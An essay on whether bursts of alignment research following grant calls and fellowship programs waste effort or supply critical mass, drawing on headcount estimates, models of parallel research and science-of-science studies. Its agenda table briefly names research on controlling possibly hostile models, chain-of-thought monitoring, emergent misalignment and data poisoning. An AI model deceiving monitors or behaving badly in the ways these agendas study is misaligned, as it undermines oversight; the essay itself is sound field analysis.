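# Whether research surges after alignment programs waste effort or supply critical mass

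## What is a research surge in alignment, and what is disputed about it?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Some alignment researchers train chatbots to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, some look inside neural networks for signs of deception, and a few prove theorems about agents that don't exist yet. They divide the work into agendas, which are lines of research that share a method and an account of how that method would help.

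A research surge occurs when many researchers take up one agenda within months and papers on it multiply. Surges often follow steering programs, which are grant calls, prizes, fellowships or mentoring schemes meant to move researchers toward chosen agendas. Observers disagree about whether surges help the field. Some think they waste effort, because researchers write many similar papers while nobody works on good alternatives. Others think they supply critical mass, claiming that an agenda yields little until enough people work on it and much more after that. The usual example on both sides is sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into pieces that researchers hope to be able to read.

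### How many people do this work

Most counts cover "technical AI safety", which is somewhat broader than alignment. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work at 67 active organisations, and about 500 more people in policy, governance and advocacy. The same author estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff for 2022. The fitted growth rate for technical staff is 21% a year.

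These numbers are rough estimates. The author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made a self-described intuitive guess of 15 people at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic. One reader replied that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had passed 40. Another noticed that the figures for past years had all been revised upward, and inferred that the true current total was probably 50 to 100% higher, which would put the technical field between 900 and 1,200 people.

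Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* breaks the field down by agenda. Arb spent only about two hours on each entry, so the ranges are wide.

| Agenda | What the researchers do | Estimated full-time equivalents | Outputs listed for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust models through ordinary training | over 500 | 18 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out the algorithms inside a network | 100–200 | 33 |
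| Safeguards | Build filters and monitors around a deployed model | over 100 | 6 |
| Sparse coding (mostly sparse autoencoders) | Split internal activity into readable parts | 50–100 | 44 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Read a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour | 10–100 | 17 |
| Control | Get safe work from a model that may be hostile | 5–50 | 22 |
| Emergent misalignment | Study how narrow bad training spreads | 10–50 | 17 |
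| Data poisoning defence | Keep planted examples out of training data | 5–20 | 3 |

The first row is nearly as large as the entire field in the other count. The two counts differ on whether training a commercial model to follow instructions is alignment research. The field has several hundred people without those who do this work, and more than a thousand with them. The field is small either way. Arb Research puts safety teams below 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies, and Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

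The last column also shows why it matters whether one counts outputs or people. Sparse coding has the longest list of outputs in the table, and safeguards one of the shortest, though more people work on safeguards. Much safeguards work presumably goes into products. A surge can therefore look bigger in papers than in people, and counting forum posts makes it look bigger still. A comment under *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* cites a study in which alignment posts and preprints together rose from under 20 a year in 2017 to over 400 in 2022, with posts growing much faster than preprints.

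### How a steering program steers

A grant call offers money for work on topics that the funder has named. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) is a loose call that offers up to $50,000 in credits on the company's model-training service for safety research on models that anyone can download. It lists directions the company finds promising, such as training a model to defend computer systems without making it much better at attacking them, but invites other ideas too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* announces more than $5 million for eleven grantees, selected through narrower calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content. OpenAI's 2023 grants for weak-to-strong generalization and Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals are other examples.

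With a prize, the sponsor sets a question and pays for the best answer after the work is done. Every entrant works on the same question and most win nothing, so prizes encourage parallel attempts by design.

Mentoring programs also influence what newcomers work on. MATS, a nonprofit that trains newcomers in alignment and security research, gives its fellows $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing, and pairs them with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* describes how applicants choose among tracks and mentor-led streams, so the choice of mentors largely determines the topics. Ryan Kidd, writing for MATS, said that the program took 100 fellows twice a year and that 80% of those who took part before 2025 now work on AI safety. Two hundred fellows a year is equal to a third of the 600 technical staff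 in the headcount above, and in 2026 the program moved to three cohorts a year. Fellows stay for only part of a year, but in a program of that size a single popular stream could double a ten-person agenda. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* collects the projects offered by four such programs in late 2026 and describes each project as a bet by senior researchers on where the field should train its next members.

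### What "waste" can mean

People who call a surge wasteful may be making quite different complaints.

The most obvious form of waste is duplication. A paper is redundant if its result would have been available anyway and it adds no useful check on that result. If two teams run the same method on the same model in the same month, and make the same questionable assumption, the second paper is redundant. A replication repeats earlier work in a way that changes how far people should trust the result. A team that writes its own code and tries a different model has done something useful whether or not it gets the same answer. Arb Research's list includes an open-source replication of a method that Anthropic had introduced for comparing two versions of a model. Counting it as a duplicate because the method was old would overlook both the check and the public code.

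A surge can also have low marginal value without any duplication. Marginal value is what one more researcher or paper adds, not the average value of those already there. For example, the fortieth variation on a training recipe may be new and correct but interest almost nobody.

Another complaint is that a surge draws researchers away from better work. This can be true even if every paper in the surge was worth writing, because the same people might have done more good on another agenda. It is the hardest of these complaints to establish because it depends on the value of papers nobody wrote, whereas one can find duplicates by reading the existing papers.

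### What "critical mass" can mean

The defence also consists of several claims. One is that a surge brings enough users to justify building shared tools. Few people will write and maintain a software library for three users, or spend scarce computing time on models for others to study. With a hundred users the work is worthwhile, and the next project can reuse the results.

Another is that results accumulate. A finding about one layer of one small model means little until others have studied neighbouring layers and larger models with comparable methods, and there are enough informed readers to catch mistakes. A lone researcher on a neglected agenda has to do all of this, and usually can't.

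Defenders also say that a larger group of researchers finds failures sooner. The more people try a method on practical tasks, the earlier someone should get a negative result, a finding that the method does not do what its supporters hoped. If an agenda is going to fail, it is better to learn that after two years than after ten. But this benefit depends on what the researchers do. Fifty who each propose an improvement, and never compare the method with a simpler one, may take longer to find the problem than three who run the comparison, and the larger group also has more careers that depend on the answer.

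### Why both sides can be right

Both claims can be true of the same surge. Suppose one produces fifty papers. The first few add little because researchers don't have the tools yet. The next papers add much more, and the last ones add little because the good questions have run out.

| Papers | Points each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 1 | 5 |
| 6–25 | 10 | 200 |
| 26–40 | 4 | 60 |
| 41–50 | 1 | 10 |

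The fifty papers earn 275 points, an average of 5.5. If a paper on any other topic would have earned 3, fifty of those would have earned 150, so the surge was a clear success. The fiftieth paper was still a mistake, since it earned 1 point when its author could have earned 3 on another topic. If the last ten authors had chosen other topics, the total would have been 295. A defender who cites the average and a critic who cites the fiftieth paper both report the numbers correctly.

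The early papers also matter, because a funder who reviewed the agenda after the fifth paper would have seen only 1 point per paper, well below the usual 3, and might have shut it down just before it produced good results.

The neglected alternative might instead follow the same curve as the surge. If five of the authors who joined the surge late moved there, they would earn 1 point each, the same as before. If ten moved together, they would earn 55 points in total instead of 10. So critical mass can be as much an argument for starting a second crowd as for defending the existing one, provided that enough people move at once.

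In practice, nobody has the scores, and much of the dispute about surges is over where an agenda currently sits on such a curve.

### Did the program cause the surge?

Suppose a funder announces a call in January and papers on the topic triple by December. The call may not have caused the increase. Funders read the same papers as everyone else and often name an agenda because a striking result has just made it exciting, and that result might have attracted researchers without any funding. A popular mentor can have the same effect, since students who would have followed that person to any topic are counted as converts to this one. Some applicants redescribe their existing work in the words of the call. The whole field is also growing. At 21% a year it doubles in under four years, so an agenda that merely keeps pace will also double, even if no funder steers researchers toward it.

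Emergent misalignment illustrates this attribution problem. The term refers to the surprising finding that a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour may start behaving badly in many unrelated ways. Arb Research calls this a new agenda that quickly led to a stream of work, and lists 17 outputs, starting with the paper by Jan Betley and colleagues that reported the effect. It also records more than $1 million in funding from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. A list of outputs doesn't show whether the paper or the funding drew researchers to the topic.

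Better evidence is possible in principle. Project start dates would help, because a call cannot have caused a project that began before it. Tracking rejected applicants would help more. If most of them took up the agenda anyway, the program probably moved few people into it, though it may have sped up their work. Researchers could also look for agendas that had an equally striking first paper but no call. Good comparisons are scarce, though, because there are so few sizable agendas.

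### The argument in 2022

People were arguing about headcount and progress before sparse autoencoders or OpenAI's grants attracted many researchers. In 2022, two writers argued on an online forum that pessimism about alignment was premature, partly because so few people had tried to solve it. They counted about 150 people working full-time on technical safety, up from about five a decade earlier, though the later headcount puts the 2022 figure at 300. They thought the problem probably needed tens of thousands of researchers over several decades, and that slow progress from such a small group was no reason for despair. On this view, adding researchers is itself progress, or at least contributes to later progress.

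A commenter rejected the premise, arguing that companies with a hard technical problem assign their best people to it, not ten thousand people. According to the commenter, senior alignment researchers were already spending their time on newcomers and complaining that their working environment had got worse. Ten thousand people working from confused ideas would end up pursuing whatever was easy to measure. The commenter also expected exploration to fall as the field grew, because large groups push their members toward conformity, and reported that the number of promising new agendas had dropped over the previous five years.

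One of the original writers answered that more people means more attempts, and that ten thousand researchers could be spread over hundreds of organisations. Another participant pointed to the rapid growth in new research groups. The commenter agreed that there were many new groups but saw almost no new agendas among them, only old ones with more people working on them.

The commenter's best point, to my reader's eye the one on which the exchange turns, concerned startups.

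Startup founders can work independently because they can eventually use money to judge roughly whether they are succeeding. Alignment has no such measure, so newcomers rely on mentors and existing groups to learn what counts as good work, and people who learn from the same few mentors tend to explore the same few ideas. If that is right, spreading researchers over hundreds of organisations does not make them independent, and mentoring schemes bring in the extra people while narrowing the range of ideas they explore.

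The evidence since then is mixed. The field has roughly doubled, and new agendas have still appeared, such as emergent misalignment, which nobody was working on in 2022. But the number of agendas depends on how finely one divides them, and the commenter's complaint was about promising agendas, which a count can't identify. The commenter also hadn't shown that growth caused the decline. Another participant suggested that the easy openings were gone, and that the first researchers had to invent agendas because there were none to join, while later ones could pick an existing agenda.

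## In theory, how many researchers should work on one idea?

The forum writers of 2022 disagreed about what one more researcher adds, and a simple model shows what the answer depends on. Suppose each researcher makes one attempt at a problem, and each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. Then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If one success is enough, a newcomer makes a difference only by succeeding when the other n people all fail. The probability of that is p(1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks with every person who joins.

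Now suppose there are 40 researchers and two equally valuable problems. Each attempt has a 5% chance of success on the easier problem and a 2% chance on the harder one. The first 18 people should work on the easier problem, because even the eighteenth adds 0.021 to the chance of solving it, while the first person on the harder problem would add only 0.020. The nineteenth should start on the harder problem, because they would add slightly less than 0.020 to the easier one. If each remaining person also goes where they add more, 24 people end up on the easier problem and 16 on the harder. The chances of solving them are then 0.708 and 0.276, which makes 0.98 expected successes. Putting all 40 on the easier problem would give 0.87.

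As with the fifty papers earlier, the average for a crowd of 40 looks good, at 0.022 each, but the fortieth person adds only 0.007. The exact split hardly matters, since twenty people on each problem would still give 0.97. The big loss comes from putting no one on the harder problem.

### Paying for several attempts at once

Economists studied this kind of choice during the Cold War, when the US Air Force had to decide how many competing designs to pay for. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, concluded that parallel projects make the most sense when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system.

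Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, retells and then criticises a worked example from Nelson's 1961 article on the subject. A prototype fighter aircraft costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. With probability 0.4, the test shows that the design is good, and finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it takes another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the whole project is expected to take $90 million and 58 months. Building two and developing the better one reduces this to $88 million and 50.8 months, so the second prototype, which seems wasteful, saves both money and time. Beyond two, extra prototypes still save time but raise the expected cost. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three is the best number.

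Scherer objected that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another. If the Air Force builds a second prototype only when the first disappoints, and a third only when the second does, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, but the work takes 65.7 months. By Nelson's figures, building three prototypes at once is better than building them in sequence only if a month's delay costs more than about $540,000. Alignment researchers who expect dangerous AI systems within a few years have strong reason to avoid delay and should tolerate many simultaneous attempts, while those who expect decades of research should be more willing to wait for the first results.

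A funder can compromise by funding attempts in waves. Scherer calculated the returns on projects that each had a 1% chance of success and found that two waves were substantially more profitable than one, while third and fourth waves added little. So a funder gets most of the benefit of waiting by making one round of grants, reading the results and then making another.

All of this assumes that the attempts differ. In one of Scherer's simulations, 100 darts land at random on a board with 100 targets, and about 36 hit a target that another dart has already hit. Scherer warns that the returns fall further if the throwers favour the same part of the board. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones allowed for duplication in a model of economic growth by raising the number of researchers to a power no greater than 1. If the power is one half, four times as many researchers produce only twice as many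 new ideas a year. Some duplication is worthwhile because it raises the chance that somebody succeeds, but *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* shows that competing firms can duplicate far more work than is worthwhile, because each firm considers its own chance of success and ignores how its entry affects everyone else's.

### When small groups get nowhere

Critical mass is the claim that a researcher becomes more useful because others have joined, an effect that none of these models includes. The simplest version takes the example with 40 researchers and adds the condition that no attempt on a problem can succeed until 25 people are working on it.

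| On the easier problem | On the harder problem | Expected successes, no threshold | Expected successes, threshold of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 25 | 15 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| 24 | 16 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 0 | 40 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The split that was best without a threshold is now worthless, and the best plan is to put everyone on the easier problem. But the best plan depends on the size of the field. With ten more researchers, for a total of 50, splitting them into two groups of 25 would be better, giving 1.12 expected successes compared with 0.92 for a single group.

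A threshold this sharp isn't very plausible. It is hard to think of a research problem on which 24 people accomplish nothing and 25 accomplish a great deal. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher of science Kitcher used a smoother curve. He imagined a group of chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule and can choose between two methods. The chance that a method works rises slowly with the first few chemists, then quickly "once a critical mass of workers has been assembled", and levels off when the method has all the people it can use. If a method can use m chemists, then n chemists give it a fraction 3(n/m)² − 2(n/m)³ of its maximum chance of success. A tenth of the full number give it about 3% of that maximum, and half of them give it half.

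Kitcher recommends putting everyone on the better method if it can use the whole workforce, and dividing them if half the workforce or less is enough for either method. Between these cases, it is often best to give both methods slightly fewer people than they need. The example, with 40 researchers and m = 25, is one such case. On Kitcher's curve, 24 people achieve more than 99% of what is possible on the easier problem, and the other 16 achieve 70% of what is possible on the harder one, whereas the same split achieved nothing under the sharp threshold.

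A defender of concentration therefore has to show that the gains from group size continue up to roughly the size of the whole field, not just that larger groups do better at first. That seems unlikely for alignment as a whole, which has at least several hundred technical researchers, while most agendas have a few dozen. It could well be true of a small pool, such as the people who can train and study very large models. The threshold may also depend little on headcount. If small groups fail because they lack a software library or trained models to study, a funder could pay a few engineers to provide these instead of recruiting 25 researchers.

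### Why nobody leaves the crowd

Even if researchers know the best way to divide themselves among methods, they may not do it. In Kitcher's story, the chemists all agree that one method gives an individual a better chance, so they all use it and "are still working on the problem."

Kitcher then supposes that the chemists only want a prize. If a method works, everyone using it is equally likely to win, so each chemist's chance of winning is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. A less promising method with few users may therefore offer a better chance of winning, so selfish chemists spread across the methods, unlike the high-minded ones. Under some conditions, they come close to the best division for the community.

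But researchers can get stuck on one method when the other needs a critical mass. Suppose 40 chemists all use a method that works with probability 0.5, so that each has a 0.0125 chance of the prize. The neglected method would work with probability 0.4 if 16 people used it. On Kitcher's curve, a chemist who tried it alone would have a chance of only 0.0045, so nobody switches. Three chemists switching together would still have slightly worse chances than if they had stayed. Four would each have a better chance, 0.0156, and others would then have a reason to follow until about 18 had switched. The chance that somebody finds the structure would rise from 0.5 to 0.9, since Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods never both succeed.

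Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory head who can take a group of students along to a less popular agenda. A grant call or a mentoring stream could do the same. This is the best theoretical case for programs that steer researchers, and it supports using them to start a second group there, because researchers were going to join the popular agenda anyway.

Michael Strevens, another philosopher, has asked whether scientists' ordinary rewards solve the problem. Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) defends this apparently unfair custom for cases in which a second success would bring society little benefit. Latecomers to a crowded problem can expect little credit, so they have a reason to go elsewhere. *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) examines how the rule can fail. Strevens defines herding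 as an outcome in which one research program has well over the optimal number of researchers. Showing that herding has occurred therefore requires showing what the optimal number was, which critics of popular agendas often don't do.

*Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that the rule discourages replication, and that the case for it depends on strong assumptions about how well findings replicate. With fewer researchers working on an idea, there may also be fewer people to check its results.

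The rule may not restrain alignment researchers much. It discourages latecomers only if they get little for coming second, and a competent follow-up on a fashionable agenda may still earn its author a fellowship or a job. Caution can also sustain herding, as Weisberg (2013) found in *Modeling herding behavior and its risks*, which models scientists who are reluctant to take research risks. Paying them to take risks had a small but significant effect on the community's progress.

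### What a failure tells everyone else

The problems discussed so far can all be solved in principle. In alignment, the idea behind an agenda may be wrong, in which case more attempts can't succeed, but they can still show that the idea is wrong.

Suppose researchers begin with even odds that an idea is sound. Each attempt has a 95% chance of failing if the idea is sound and is certain to fail if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each reported failure therefore multiplies the odds that the idea is sound by 0.95. After 20 failures the odds are 0.36 to 1, so the probability that the idea is sound has dropped from 50% to about 26%. After 60 failures it is about 4%.

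This changes which problem researchers should choose. An attempt on the doubtful idea starts with a 2.5% chance of success (half of 5%), which is better than the 2% chance on the harder problem from the earlier example. Eight reported failures lower this to just below 2%, so the next researcher should work on the harder problem. If all 40 had started on the same day, they would have learned this only after making their attempts.

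The benefit disappears if nobody hears about the failures. If authors publish only 5 of 20 failures, a reader who counts papers will put the idea's chances at 44% when they should be 26%. If they publish none, the reader stays at 50%. A reader who knew that 20 teams had tried, and trusted that any success would be announced, could infer the unpublished failures, but outsiders seldom know how many teams have tried.

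A flaw shared by all the attempts does similar damage, even if every result is published. If 20 teams use the same training recipe and therefore succeed or fail together, their 20 failures count as one, and the probability that the idea is sound falls only to 49%. If instead there is an even chance that the recipe makes every attempt fail, even if the idea is sound, 20 failures lower the probability to 40%, and further failures can't take it below a third. The field would then learn almost nothing from a two-hundredth paper using that recipe, but might learn a good deal from one team using a different one.

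Many researchers working on one idea can find out early that it is bad if they report their failures and work in different ways. A program that gives everyone the same mentor, codebase and test makes the work easier, but it also makes the failures less informative.

### Can researchers hear too much from each other?

The philosopher Kevin Zollman argued in 2007 and 2010 that sharing everything at once can backfire, even though reported failures are useful. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains Zollman's models and reruns them over a much wider range of conditions.

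Doctors might have to choose between an old drug, which they know works half the time, and a new one, which works 50.1% of the time, without knowing whether the new drug is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every doctor uses whichever drug looks better, then updates that opinion based on their own results and those of any colleagues they are in contact with. If the new drug has a run of bad luck and every doctor sees the results, they may all go back to the old drug. Nobody would then be collecting data on the new one, so nobody would discover the mistake. If each doctor hears from only two neighbours, a few will probably miss the bad results and keep using the new drug until the evidence improves. In Zollman's simulations, sparsely connected groups learned more slowly but were right more often.

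Rosenstock and colleagues found that sparse connection helps only in hard cases. With ten doctors, each treating 1,000 patients a round, its advantage was below two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and gone at 52.5%. Larger groups also benefited less from sparse connection. With 100 doctors and the original tiny difference between the drugs, the fully connected group reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs and the sparse group in all of them. But the fully connected group took 20 rounds on average and the sparse group took 1,977, about 100 times as long for a gain of less than one percentage point.

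Zollman's historical example is also doubtful. On the usual account, a large 1954 study by the gastroenterologist Palmer found no bacteria in the stomach because its method was unsuitable for detecting them, and this persuaded researchers to abandon the correct idea that bacteria cause ulcers. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) analysed the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's study and concluded that researchers had largely abandoned the idea before he published. Radomski and colleagues think other historical examples may be hard to find.

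Zollman's worry still applies somewhat to alignment. The effect is strongest when groups are small, each batch of data is small and the options are nearly equal. Those conditions fit ten people comparing two similar methods on a few models, but they fit a surge with a hundred participants poorly. Rosenstock and colleagues are unsure which real communities resemble the model, and they suggest better remedies than limiting communication. Some researchers can keep working on the option that looks worse, or the field can require more data before it drops anything. But Wu and O'Connor (2023) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that whatever preserves alternatives can also delay agreement on a theory that works.

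*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) simulates how scientists use each other's results to choose their next project. The scientists move over a landscape. Each location is a way of studying a topic, and its height is the importance of what one would learn there. Groups of followers, who lean toward what others have already found, did worse than scientists who ignored each other. Mavericks, who avoid approaches that someone has already taken, did far better than either, and adding them to a group of followers made the followers more productive.

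This result can't settle the argument about critical mass, though critics of surges may like it. In Weisberg and Muldoon's landscape, a lone scientist who reaches a location learns everything it has to offer, so the simulation assumes from the start that scientists don't need others working at the same location. But it does capture the open-endedness of most research, which Kitcher's example of the chemists misses. Weisberg and Muldoon observe that the models of Kitcher and Strevens suit races with a single finish, such as the search for the structure of DNA, while most research has no such end, and one group's discovery gives other groups something to build on. Most alignment agendas are also open-ended. A second success there can still be worth having, so p(1 − p)ⁿ understates the value of latecomers' work.

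### Do alignment researchers add up?

Every calculation above treats researchers as units that a funder can move from one problem to another. One experienced alignment researcher has argued, in a widely discussed forum essay, that this doesn't hold for the best researchers. The essay says researchers "stack" if four times as many of them finish the job in about a quarter of the time, which would require a power of 1 in Jones's model. The author saw little stacking among people able to lead research. Each newcomer with a promising intuition started in a new direction, which didn't speed up anyone already in the field. Assistants might double a leader's speed, but the author had tried several ways to get leaders to work on one program, and none had worked.

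The essay illustrates the worry with a model that its author calls crude. If every leader's approach would succeed after exactly 30 years of work, the answer arrives 30 years after the first leader starts, no matter how many more are added.

A commenter found it odd to treat the 30 years as fixed. Suppose instead that each approach takes 30 years on average, with the same chance of succeeding each year until it does. With n independent approaches, the expected wait for the first success is 30/n years, the same as if all n leaders worked on one project and their efforts added up perfectly. This is the earlier model of independent attempts, with years in place of researchers. Another commenter accepted the point but noted that some of the work may have to happen in order, however many people there are. If every approach needs 10 years of groundwork and then 20 more on average, ten leaders can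 expect an answer after 12 years, and a hundred leaders only reduce that to 10.2.

Others disputed the observation itself. One commenter said several groups were already working side by side on mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks' internal computations, and on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check. The commenter also suggested that the direction itself may be the problem if someone has spent years failing to interest anybody else in it. Another blamed incentives, saying that academic journals force authors to build on earlier work, while alignment forums reward people for inventing their own terms. A third thought that a few failed attempts at coordination prove little, since good researchers are seldom good managers and even good managers don't expect four times the staff to finish in a quarter of the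 time.

The essay is persuasive about people who start agendas but much less so about people who join them. Newcomers can contribute to an agenda that has an agreed method and a list of open questions, but not to one that exists mainly as its founder's intuition. Steering programs mostly supply joiners, so they should do best on well-developed agendas, which are also the most likely to be crowded. They can do little for a neglected idea until somebody has turned it into questions that others can work on.

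One of the replies strengthens the case for dispersion. When researchers take separate paths, those who start later can read what happened on each and avoid the dead ends. Separate efforts add up this way, but slowly, and only if researchers write down where they got stuck.

### When people arrive at the same problem separately

A group of people working on one problem may also be evidence that the problem is a good one. In an interview, one alignment researcher said that people's views tend to converge the longer they work in the field. The researcher gave the example of three people, including themselves, who had started from very different directions and were now all working on what abstraction is and where human concepts come from. A forum commenter concluded that such people shouldn't switch to different problems merely for the sake of variety.

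Several researchers working on the same problem is stronger evidence that the problem is central to the field if they chose it independently. Suppose a researcher thinking alone would choose a given problem with probability 0.3 if it is central and 0.1 if it isn't, and an observer initially gives it a 10% chance of being central. Three independent choices multiply the odds by 27 and raise that chance to 75%. If one researcher chose the problem and the other two simply followed, only the first choice is evidence, and the chance rises to 25%.

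A surge that follows a grant call or a popular mentor is mostly of the second type, so its size is weak evidence of the topic's merits. A funder can get better evidence from what researchers were choosing to work on before the call went out. Even then, agreement that a problem matters doesn't show that the usual approach to it is good, or that twenty more people should work on it.

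## Do crowded fields in other sciences build knowledge faster and drop failures sooner?

In Kitcher's model, the first few chemists to work on a method add little, the next ones add a lot, and later ones add almost nothing. Kitcher assumed this curve without data. Researchers who study science have since tried to measure how the quality of work depends on the number of people doing it. Medicine and genetics also offer some well-documented examples of crowded fields whose central claim was doubtful or already settled.

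### How many colleagues help

*Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size* (Kenna and Berche, 2010) compares the research quality of university groups with their number of staff. It uses grades from the UK's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, in which reviewers judged each group's research. Kenna and Berche combined each group's grades into one quality score, using the formula by which English funders allocated money at the time. The formula gave top-grade work a weight of seven, second-grade work three, third-grade work one, and anything lower zero.

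In applied mathematics, where the 45 groups ranged from one person to about 80, research quality rose steadily with group size up to 12 or 13 people and much more slowly after that. Kenna and Berche attribute this pattern to conversations between colleagues. Each member of a group of ten has nine colleagues to talk to, compared with three in a group of four. If each of these connections helps equally, quality per head rises in a straight line as the group grows. But nobody can work closely with an unlimited number of colleagues, so past a certain size the group splits into smaller ones and quality rises more slowly.

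They define critical mass as half the size at which the gains fade. Suppose, using invented numbers, that quality per head is 20 points plus 2 for each member, up to 12 members, and stays at 44 points in larger groups. One more recruit then adds 34 points to the total output of a group of three, 46 to a group of six, 62 to a group of ten and 44 to a group of twenty. Critical mass here is about six, the size at which a recruit starts to add more than they would in a large group.

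By this definition, the critical mass was at most 2 in pure mathematics, about 6 in applied mathematics, 13 in physics and 20 in medical sciences. For computer science, three different fits worked about equally well and gave critical masses of 6, 16 and 25. Engineering showed no clear pattern, so Kenna and Berche left it out.

These results support a mild version of the critical mass claim. Colleagues help more as a group grows toward its natural size, but quality rises from the second member onward, and even the smallest groups achieve something. Kenna and Berche describe groups below critical mass as vulnerable to extinction, but they calculated critical mass from the size at which a recruit adds most, and didn't check which groups had closed. They advise funders to build up medium-sized groups, even by moving staff out of large ones.

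It is also uncertain whether size improves quality or quality drives size, since good departments attract money and grow. Kenna and Berche reply that if quality drove size, the two would rise together up to the maximum score, with no breakpoint. This isn't conclusive, because a breakpoint could also appear if the biggest departments owe their size mostly to student numbers. The result also depends on how quality is judged. *Academic research groups* (2015), a later paper on the same model, acknowledges that several analyses using citation counts have found no critical mass.

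This evidence concerns the size of research groups, not of whole fields. For a field of 1,200 people, Kenna and Berche's results favour a hundred groups of twelve over four enormous institutes. A funder can't use them to judge whether researchers would learn more if the field had fifty such groups, or two hundred.

### When a field joins up

The best evidence for critical mass in whole fields comes from co-authorship records. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015) followed nine fields over several decades. Early on, each field consisted of small clusters of co-authors with no links between them. As more people arrived, links grew faster than the number of authors, and in a typical field, doubling the authors multiplied the links by about 2.3. At some point the clusters started to merge into one network that eventually included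 nearly everyone.

| Field | Authors when the clusters began to merge | Authors by the end of the data |
|---|---|---|
| H5N1 influenza | 18 | 66,629 |
| Scrapie and prions | 61 | 14,620 |
| Cosmic inflation | 114 | 3,410 |
| Quantum computing | 171 | 7,518 |
| String theory | 915 | 25,022 |
| Nanotechnology | 1,460 | 333,990 |
| Sustainability science | 6,285 | 36,984 |

Bettencourt and Kaiser interpret the merger as the moment when a topic becomes a field, because people can only collaborate widely once they share questions, concepts and methods. In their earlier work, cold fusion, the study of a supposed nuclear reaction at room temperature, was the only field that didn't grow denser. People joined it, but the average author had no more links than before.

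Cold fusion supports the view that density matters better than it supports the view that a funder can create density by adding people, since the obvious reason for the failure is that the newcomers had no reliable effect to share. *Visual Conceptualizations and Models of Science* (2009) summarises an earlier paper by Bettencourt, Kaiser and Jasleen Kaur, which found that networks grow denser after a period of discovery, as shared concepts and tools draw people together. If so, the giant network is largely a result of success.

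The table also can't be used to decide how many people to recruit, because its largest threshold is about 350 times its smallest and nobody could have known any of them in advance. All nine fields grew large, so the table can't show whether joining up makes a field productive. Testing that would require a sample of topics that attracted a few hundred authors and then died. It would also require some measure of what each field found out, since a dense network of co-authors can still be wrong.

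### When a field gets very large

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that large fields progress more slowly, using a far bigger dataset of 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in 241 subjects. They expected large fields to stagnate for two reasons. Readers who can't keep up rely on famous papers to make sense of new ones, so authors tie their work to those famous papers. When new ideas arrive too quickly, they also compete for attention, and none gets enough to spread.

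Citation data fit this account. The ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers changes less from year to year when the field is larger. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next is 0.25 in a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one that publishes 100,000. Citations also become more concentrated. In electrical engineering, the less-cited half of papers received 43.7% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, but slightly over 20% when it published 50,000.

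Chu and Evans also used an index of disruption based on what later authors cite. A paper scores above zero and counts as disruptive if later authors cite it without the older works it drew on, and scores below zero and counts as developing those works if they mostly cite it together with them. The last column below shows Chu and Evans's estimates multiplied by the size of the field.

| Papers a year | Share scoring above zero | Share in the most disruptive 5% of all papers | Number of those papers a year |
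|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

Taken at face value, the estimates imply that larger fields produce a much smaller share of highly disruptive papers but a greater number of them. The first 1,000 papers in a field include one highly disruptive paper for every 11 published, the next 9,000 add one for every 33, and the next 90,000 add one for every 375. Additional papers therefore contribute less as a field grows, which is a more modest finding than the word "stagnation" suggests. These calculations are rough because the estimates combine different subjects and years.

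Chu and Evans acknowledge that they can't rule out other causes. Fields usually get older as they get larger, and researchers in an old field may keep citing the same papers because they have found good ones. Chu and Evans found an effect of size beyond the effect of time, which weakens that explanation, but size wasn't assigned at random. The disruption index could also fall because reference lists get longer. A later paper is then more likely to share a reference with the one it cites, which makes both look less disruptive. A field of 100,000 papers a year also contains many smaller communities, where progress may be healthy, but Chu and Evans say they lack the methods to examine these at scale.

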